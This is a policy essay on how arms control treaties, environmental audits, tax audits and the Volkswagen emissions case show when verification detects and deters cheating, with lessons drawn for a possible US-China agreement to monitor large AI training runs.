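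Testing had begun by about 2008, and the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. It relied on its own intelligence because inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. The NATO allies endorsed the charge in 2018, but Russia has never accepted it. The United States restricted exports to two Russian firms in 2017 and left the treaty in 2019.

### Where states cheated and how others found out

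| Case | Main location | Time before exposure | First strong lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Undeclared buildings and sites | About 9 years | A defector, after Iraq lost a war |
| Soviet Union, biological | Institutes it did not have to declare | 14 years | A defector |
| North Korea, plutonium | A declared nuclear complex | A few months after the false declaration | Samples that inspectors took |
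| Syria, chemical | Undeclared sites | Under 1 year for the first gaps, 12 for the hidden munitions | OPCW checks on the declaration |
| Iran, nuclear | Undeclared sites | About 17 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Russia, missile | A known test range | About 6 years | American intelligence |

Of the six violations, only North Korea's took place mainly at a declared site. Four took place mainly away from declared sites, and Russia's took place at a known test range where inspections had ended.

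Of the six cases, insiders provided the first strong lead in two, and samples, intelligence and a special OPCW team each provided it in one. The lead in the sixth case, Iran, could count as either insider information or intelligence. Routine inspection exposed none of the six, unless one counts the visits on which inspectors took the North Korean samples.

These totals understate what inspectors contributed. In Iraq and Iran, other people told inspectors where to look, and the inspectors then established what had happened there. Without access, inspectors cannot check a tip, so it remains one government's word against another's, as in the Russian case. A regime for AI developers would also need a way for employees to report violations and a right to investigate those reports.

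*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews a larger set of nuclear cases. The seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after promising not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Under the IAEA's older rules, inspectors initially missed secret facilities or other weapons work in all of them except North Korea. But none of the seven obtained a nuclear weapon while still a member of the treaty, and Baker finds no attempt to divert a bomb's worth of material from an inspected plant, though Iraq's plan for its reactor fuel came closest.

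Inspections of declared plants may therefore have worked by pushing states that cheat to use secret plants instead, as the game theory predicts. This is still useful, because building a secret plant costs more and takes longer than diverting material from an existing one.

### Why the cases give no detection rate

A list like this includes only violations that someone discovered. If every serious violation had a 90% chance of becoming public, six known cases would suggest about seven in total. If the chance were 10%, they would suggest about 60. The list doesn't show which figure is closer, so it gives a minimum for the amount of cheating but can't be used to estimate how often checks succeed.

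Comparing detection methods by their famous cases will tend to make inspections look worse than they are. When inspectors notice an error early, they may persuade the state to correct its declaration, and nobody will remember the episode as a treaty violation. Programmes that inspectors miss can grow for years and then make headlines when a defector exposes them.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programmes remain secret. States often want others to know about their weapons, since a secret weapon deters nobody, and only two of the ten countries that acquired them were slow to say so. New leaders also reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa. The first reason is much weaker for biological weapons, because any state that admits to having them also admits a violation. It is also weak for an AI company, which gains nothing by announcing that it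 skipped a safety test.

Baker also finds that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, but only two serious violations are known to have tested them: Iran's undeclared activities under the IAEA's stronger rules, and Russia's missile. A system that caught just 22% of violations would still have about a 5% chance of catching both. The Russian case is also a poor test of the full INF system, because INF inspections had stopped years earlier.

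Wasil and colleagues compare five international agreements and conclude that the lack of inspections undermined the ban on biological weapons. The length of the Soviet programme supports this, but the paper describes only one main case of non-compliance for each agreement, too few to compare how often states cheat with and without inspectors. Iraq also hid its programme for nine years while inspectors regularly visited the country, so inspectors' access matters as much as their presence.

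### Suspicions that proved wrong

In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned that November and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began destroying, but no stocks of banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. Their own investigators then searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

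Several kinds of evidence had failed at once. An Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball, had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Documents about a uranium purchase in Niger were forgeries. Iraq's earlier deception made its denials hard to believe. It had also destroyed many of its weapons in secret without full records, so it could not prove they were gone.

Inspections that find nothing do little to change the mind of a government that is already nearly certain a state has banned weapons. If officials are 95% sure, their confidence should fall to 50% only if the inspections had about a 95% chance of finding the weapons. Few officials in Washington believed that the inspectors were that good. The officials' mistake was being so certain in the first place, since much of their confidence rested on sources that nobody had properly checked.

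Two smaller cases were similar. In 1998, American analysts suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but American inspectors who entered in 1999 found empty tunnels. Also in 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan after testing a secretly collected soil sample, which it said contained an ingredient of nerve gas. Tests commissioned by the factory's owner found no trace of it. A single sample with no agreed record of who collected and handled it is much weaker evidence than samples that international inspectors take and several laboratories test.

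False suspicions are also hard to count, because clearing a state usually takes far more access than accusing it. We know how wrong the case against Iraq was only because an occupying army searched the country.

### What happens after detection

Detection deters only if the violator expects to suffer for it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He separated four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. In *After Detection – What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961), Iklé asked whether governments would act once they had caught a violator, and the six cases offer a rough test of whether they do.

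| Violator | Exposed | First formal penalty connected with the violation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Sanctions over Kuwait, which the UN extended until Iraq disarmed | None |
| Soviet Union | 1989 | None | – |
| North Korea | 1992 | UN sanctions in 2006, after missile and nuclear tests | 14 years |
| Syria | 2014 | Loss of its OPCW voting rights in 2021 | 7 years |
| Iran | 2002 | UN sanctions in 2006 | 4 years |
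| Russia | 2014 | US export restrictions on two firms in 2017 | 3 years |

Iklé's doubts look justified. Only Iraq and Iran faced heavy penalties for their violations within five years, and Iraq faced them because it had just lost a war over something else. The Soviet Union and Russia could veto Security Council action, and neither faced UN sanctions for its violation. After North Korea was caught, its first major agreement gave it fuel and a promise of reactors.

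Syria also had Russia's backing. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria for several chemical attacks, but Russia rejected the findings, and the investigation ended in 2017 when the Security Council could not agree to extend it. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and the OPCW suspended its voting rights nine months after the decision. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 were faster and costlier, but they punished Syria for using chemical weapons, not for its false declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights under the country's new government, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

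These cases help to estimate how often detected violations are punished. If two of the six count as punished, deterring a state whose loss from punishment would be nine times its gain from cheating takes a 30% chance of detection, rather than the 10% needed if punishment were certain. With only six cases, the true rate of punishment could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The violators on the list may also have cheated because they expected mild treatment, while states that expected worse complied.

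Delay weakens deterrence too. Suppose a ruler divides the weight of a penalty by 1.15 for each year it is delayed, perhaps because someone else may be in office by then. A penalty worth nine times the gain from cheating, imposed after seven years, then counts as only 3.4 times the gain. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 10% to about 23%, even if detection always leads to punishment.

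Severe consequences for a breach can also damage verification. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Since then Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, the IAEA could inspect only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran has also never let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The attacks set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but outsiders now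 know much less about the material it already had.

### How Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

The discoveries in Iraq persuaded governments that the IAEA had to look beyond declared nuclear material. The agency began with powers it already had. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The exposure of North Korea's false declaration that same year showed how much inspectors could learn from tiny samples.

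Other changes needed new legal authority, which came with the 1997 model agreement, called the Additional Protocol. Several of its provisions address weaknesses that Iraq had exploited:

- Iraq had used undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, so states now describe every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors already there can ask to enter one at two hours' notice.
- Iraq had made enrichment equipment without reporting it, so states now report the manufacture of certain equipment and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.
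- Iraq had built plants at sites the IAEA did not know about, so inspectors can now visit some other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

The protocol is voluntary, so it is less useful against a state determined to cheat. Iran applied it from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021. Inspectors took their samples at Turquzabad, Varamin and a third site, Marivan, during the second period, so the new powers worked while Iran accepted them. The process is also slow, and Baker notes that in 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear activities.

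Baker argues that because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, governments could start with an incomplete system for AI, provided it gives them the authority to close gaps quickly when they find the political will. The Iraq case supports the idea that a weak system can improve, but it took a near miss to make governments act. They then needed six years to agree on the model protocol, and after that had to persuade each state to adopt it. AI developers change their models within weeks, so a system that relied on the same process could spend years checking for the wrong things.

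## How governments decided how much uncertainty to accept

The Additional Protocol repaired an existing system, but governments negotiating a new treaty must decide beforehand how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Technical facts limit the reasonable answers, but governments still have to choose among them. The clearest example is a dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed.

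### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification among the persistent problems in the talks. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected that the inspections would be used for spying.

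According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven. The Soviet Union had refused all inspections for a time but was again offering two or three.

The American negotiator Arthur Dean had tried to base the number of inspections on scientific estimates. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) recalled proposing one inspection for every five unexplained events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Dean was willing to stop at 20 inspections for 100 events. Better detection methods then let him suggest eight to ten inspections.

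| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting one secret test among 60 unexplained events | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 3% |
| 7 | 12% | 7% |
| 12 | 20% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 20% |

These figures are for inspectors who choose events at random. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events first, so their chances would have been better.

Suppose the harm to the Soviet government from exposure would have been nine times its gain from a secret test, and inspectors always recognised a test site. The deterrence threshold is then a 10% chance of detection. Seven inspections would have been enough if there were 60 unexplained events, but not if there were 100. If the harm would have been 20 times the gain, three inspections would just have been enough for 60 events. Seismologists could improve the count of earthquakes, but they could not measure how much Nikita Khrushchev,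 the Soviet leader, feared exposure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore describes both figures, three and seven inspections, as political judgements.

Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, proposed a way around the deadlock in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He pointed out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations, and suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections and adding two for the Kuriles alone. This would deter about as well as five inspections anywhere, because inspectors who spread five visits evenly over all earthquakes would make about two in the Kuriles anyway.

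In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, an alternative the Western powers had long favoured. Leaving out those tests settled the argument over inspections, because they were the ones that required inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty 21 days after their talks opened, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016).

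### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the first decade after 1945, American officials tended to demand near-foolproof inspection before any disarmament, while Soviet officials wanted to agree on disarmament first. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019) traces a looser standard to strategists around Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in the early 1960s. They considered verification "adequate" if it could deter militarily significant violations, or detect them in time to prevent damage to national security. Under this standard, satellites and other national intelligence could be enough for a limited treaty. The standard supported the American case for the missile agreements of the 1970s.

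Whether a violation is significant depends on the treaty's limit. Ten hidden missiles would change little if each side may keep 1,000, but a great deal if each side has promised to keep none.

Ronald Reagan's administration demanded "effective" verification instead. Its officials argued that even low-level cheating could give the Soviet Union some advantage, and that Washington needed evidence strong enough to persuade Congress to act, so they asked for inspections on Soviet territory. Gallagher finds that Reagan hoped Moscow might accept, while others, such as Richard Perle and Caspar Weinberger, wanted no treaty and favoured terms they expected Moscow to refuse.

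The "adequate" and "effective" standards of verification were worded similarly. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, a file from the debate on ratifying the INF Treaty, describes effective verification as the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Supporters of "adequate" verification could have accepted that description. The two groups disagreed about how small a violation could be and still matter, and how much proof a response would need.

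A government can also set a strict verification standard to prevent agreement. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, who led the American team, thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. In one historical count, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive methods, but the count cannot show how many of the proposals were sincere.

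Those who wanted stricter verification also had evidence for their view. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* cited a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Better inspections would not have helped much, because American satellites had already found the radar and US officials spent years arguing about how to respond.

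### The dispute over muffled explosions

Since the late 1950s, opponents of a complete test ban have argued that a state could hide an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. This technique, called decoupling, weakens the shock that reaches distant instruments. An American test in a salt cavity in 1966 showed that it works, reducing the signal about seventyfold.

Daley, drawing on Gallagher's history of these disputes, explains how both sides used the same physics. Opponents assumed that a cheating state would find suitable rock, build the cavity successfully and leak no radioactive gas, and they treated any remaining chance of evasion as enough reason to reject a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to get all of this right and what would happen to a state that failed. Experiments could measure how much a cavity muffles a blast, but they couldn't settle what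 risk of a hidden test a government should accept.

Opponents' best argument is that even small tests may be useful. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) cites a claim that explosions below 500 tons would let designers study a critical step in how a modern bomb ignites. If so, monitoring that reliably detects only larger tests could miss useful ones. But the article also quotes a former director of Los Alamos, who put the range for testing most new designs at 1,000 to 10,000 tons, and explosions of that size are harder to hide.

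In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. Senators argued publicly about undetected foreign tests and the reliability of American warheads. Gallagher thinks much of the opposition had other causes. In her view, some Republicans would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president, and others privately wanted to keep the freedom to test. Her account cannot show how many votes better monitoring would have changed, but monitoring could not have satisfied senators who objected to any limit on testing.

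*US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* (Batool, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior American official accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test in 2020. The organisation that runs the global monitoring network replied that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. This does not prove that China is innocent, since the network might miss a test that was well muffled in this way. But if the United States dismisses every clean reading for that reason, the network's data can never be used to clear a country.

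### When access reveals too much

Governments also disagree about verification because inspectors may learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main reason so few agreements exist. They argue that a state could remove the fear that it is cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere, but that states refuse because the same access would show an enemy where they are weak.

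Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from having the weapon, k is the cost of the effort, and S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance. Leaving out a discount for delay, an agreement can prevent secret arming only if

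[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the weapon appears or because monitors notice the attempt. With S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and a chance of quick success (λ) of 20%, monitors need a detection probability of at least 38%. If λ rises to 30%, they need at least 71%.

There is also an upper limit on access, because more access improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and beyond some point that state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If that point is τ = 50%, the two states can reach an agreement in the first example but not in the second.

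Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three groups of cases. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain's navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In Iraq after 1991, inspectors who could rule out hidden weapons would also have learned how to reach Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden his weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The need to protect him could explain much of the obstruction that Washington took as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

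The INF talks show that negotiators can design inspections that expose fewer secrets. American officials first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor at the gate could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

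### Why missiles were easier to limit than biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why this problem is worse for some weapons than others. They sort 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The first property determines how closely inspectors must look, and the second determines how many unrelated secrets they are likely to see.

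| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties checked by national intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaty with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: one treaty, without inspections |

By the early 1970s, long-range missiles sat in underground silos, while civilian space rockets stood on well-known launch pads. Governments could tell them apart by satellite and count the silos without learning much else. Biotechnology is harder to check because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which may also learn a company's trade secrets.

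The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is thin in places. Only two technologies fall in the easiest group and five in the hardest, and Vaynman and Volpe sorted the technologies themselves. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it lacks verification, although governments signed it.

The two papers, which share an author, also explain one important case differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the 1972 limits to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit them to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. Both changes happened in the same few years, so their effects can't be separated using this case.

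### Is secrecy the main obstacle?

Some scholars think the trade-off between transparency and security is secondary. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must first be willing to make a deal. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, doubts that China and Russia share America's aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements let supporters pursue several purposes at once.

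Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful only because secrecy keeps inspections too weak to reassure them. The test-ban record does not fit this argument well. Dean had suggested allocating inspections by earthquake zone, which would have put few in the Soviet heartland, but his Soviet counterpart showed no interest. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty whose inspection rules other governments had already accepted.

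Official statements about verification are also unreliable evidence of motive. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1984 report in which the Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons impossible to verify. SIPRI cites analysts who thought such a ban would be highly verifiable, and one who concluded that many officials opposed any ban. Secrecy clearly stopped some agreements, as in Iraq, but the cases do not show that it stopped most of the failed ones.

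### Daley's feedback loop for AI

Daley applies this history to a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare and monitor every AI training run above a set size. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so outsiders can find many of them. But the same chips may serve a commercial product, a laboratory's private research and an intelligence agency.

He predicts that these problems would reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI could make this worse, because an analyst could use it to combine harmless-looking records of chip use with hiring and power data and work out a rival's plans. A country would also have to consider what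 future systems might extract from records it hands over today.

Each step in this loop is plausible, but the demands need not escalate without limit. Suppose opponents first demand ten extra inspections, the resulting secrecy and doubt lead them to demand five more, and each later demand is half the one before. The total would approach 20 inspections. If the ratio between successive demands is constant, the total grows without limit only when each demand is at least as large as the one before.

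Governments' demands for inspection have grown in some cases and shrunk in others. Iraq came close to the full loop, since each refusal strengthened American suspicion and led to further demands. In the test-ban talks, though, better science helped reduce the American demand from 20 inspections to seven. In the INF talks, the United States asked for less because it would have had to admit Soviet inspectors in return. Reciprocity could also limit demands over AI if American companies had to accept whatever access their government demanded in China. Daley presents the loop as a danger to manage, and his argument assumes that both countries already want some agreement.

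### Revealing only the answer

The most direct way to weaken the loop is to let a checker learn only whether a country complied. The INF factory sensor did roughly this for missiles, and managed access does it less precisely for buildings. Researchers are developing privacy-preserving methods that would do the same for AI computations. Baker argues that such methods could make secrecy no harder to handle for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, where the superpowers eventually told each other where their weapon bases were.

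Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the checker can keep asking questions. Asking ten times whether a training run exceeded a chosen size could narrow about 1,000 possible sizes to one. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the question in advance. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept, a property he calls filterability. He notes that recent work has measured and reduced leakage in six limited tasks, which is far from doing so in a working system that a hostile government is trying to exploit.

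An outside body could also hold the secret information and report only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must trust that body, and the CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows why they might not. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring as complementary.

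Whatever methods they use, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept and set detection goals for hidden training runs, as the IAEA did for nuclear material. Daley suggests that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists did this for the test ban. Their work shaped the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty, but it took two decades. For AI, Daley proposes short rounds of testing that experts can revise as the technology changes.

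## Field experiments and company cases: whether audits change what firms do

Economists can randomly assign audits to factories and taxpayers, then compare those who are audited with those who aren't. They can't do this with treaties, so the evidence about states consists of individual cases that differ in many ways at once. Because AI developers are firms, the audit experiments are a useful addition to the treaty record.

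### When the factory pays its own auditor

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor makes three visits, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, and an audit firm may keep the same client for at most three years in a row. Even so, factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably did not take them.

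Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the factories, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For two years the others had a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
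- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements. Factories under the old rules paid 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within about two weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

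Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked factories still audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41% were.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
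| Particle readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Highest possible chance that a report of "within the limit" was true | 66% | 92% |

The last row follows from the others. Under the old rules, about 56% of all readings were really within the limit, but auditors reported 85% as within it. So only about 66% (56/85) of the readings reported as within the limit really were, and the regulator learned little from a clean report.

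Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The false reports therefore came mainly from the way factories hired auditors, not from a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and factories whose waste water got no further treatment averaged 191.

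But the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. They probably improved most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. If a regulator rarely punishes small violations, even the best possible audit may not deter them.

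The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. The trial's results are consistent with a drop of 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. About 30% of factories filed no audit in a typical year under either system. Two years was too short to find out whether factories would eventually bribe the engineers who did the back-checks.

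### Why the changes had to come together

The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, except for the accuracy bonus, which began a year later. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when the bonus began, which suggests it helped, although the researchers did not assign it at random.

Each change alone would probably have done less. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can keep the money and still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, the factory still chooses its auditor, so a reputation for leniency still brings the auditor business. If a factory must accept an assigned auditor but can bargain over the fee, it may pay too little for real measurements.

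Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory, including the equipment that factories installed to cut pollution, and tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300.

### More visits or better-aimed visits

The same researchers also tried a simpler reform in Gujarat, sending government inspectors more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). In a trial with 960 factories, they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

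When inspectors chose which factories to visit, they concentrated on the ones they suspected most. Half of all factories got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators, the ones the regulator punished heavily.

Suppose 10 of 100 factories are extreme polluters. A visit to a random factory reaches one of them 10% of the time. Now suppose inspectors use complaints and old readings to pick out 20 suspects, six of which are extreme polluters. A visit to a random suspect reaches an extreme polluter 30% of the time, three times as often, even though the inspectors' information is still poor, since they missed four of the ten.

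Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections at plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the trial's results, not from a direct comparison. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

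This is consistent with the game theorists' advice to inspect at random, because an inspector can visit suspects more often and still keep the dates unpredictable. Some visits to unsuspected factories are also worthwhile, because otherwise a violator that looks respectable would have no inspection to fear.

Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that American factories' air emissions fell by about 15% after an inspection. The inspections weren't random, so other causes could explain part of the fall. They also warn that a factory may reduce its air pollution by putting more waste into water. An AI developer could similarly respond to an audit by moving risky work to a part of the company that the auditor doesn't examine.

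### Danish taxpayers and independent records

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent warning letters to a random selection from both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said there was a 50% chance of one.

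The audits found that people hid only about 0.3% of the wages, interest and similar income that employers, banks and other third parties reported directly to the tax authority. They hid about two-fifths of the income that nobody else reported. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, the overall evasion rate was only about 2%.

Past audits and warning letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, and letters saying that an audit was certain had a larger effect. Neither changed how much people declared of the income reported by third parties, because they were already declaring almost all of it correctly. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay their taxes mostly because they can't hide their income, rather than because they are unwilling to cheat.

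The true evasion rate was probably higher, since even a thorough audit can miss unrecorded cash. The letters went only to employees, so the trial does not show how the self-employed would have responded.

A worker who underreports their salary on a tax return is almost certain to be caught, because a computer can compare the return with the employer's report. The employer has a reason to report the salary in full, since it can deduct wages from its taxable profit. In Gujarat, the auditor was also a third party but depended on the factory for work. An outside record is therefore good evidence only if the people who keep it have little to gain from helping someone cheat.

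For AI developers, chip sales records and electricity bills could serve the same purpose as the employer's report, because suppliers keep them for their own reasons. A company that designs its own chips and generates its own power would leave fewer such records, much as a self-employed person does. A supplier that also owns a large stake in the developer might have a reason to help it hide something. Some promises leave no outside record. For example, only the company knows whether its managers read a worrying test result before approving a release.

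### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that it advertised as clean. To approve a model, regulators ran a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a schedule of speeds published in advance. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers the wheels turn but the driver doesn't steer, so the software could detect the test. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down in ordinary driving.

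The people who found the gap were not looking for fraud. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It expected American models to prove it, and in November 2012 it asked for bids to test them. West Virginia University took on the work with a team of five and a budget of $50,000, according to Morgan (2015), in *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago*.

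Between March and May 2013 the team tested three cars, which WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) identifies as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that when they were tested on the road with portable instruments, one emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the standard was achievable on the road.

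The team delivered its report in May 2014. Volkswagen disputed the findings and began a voluntary recall that December, but the recall did not fix the problem, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. Regulators tested the repaired cars and refused to approve the next year's models unless Volkswagen explained the results. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted that the software was designed to cheat emissions tests. The cheating had lasted about seven years in the American market, including nearly 16 months after the report. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a violation notice covering about 482,000 cars, the West Virginia Press Association reported. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

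In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States to buy back or repair cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. The next year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Its total costs worldwide passed €30 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, and in 2025 a German court convicted four former managers.

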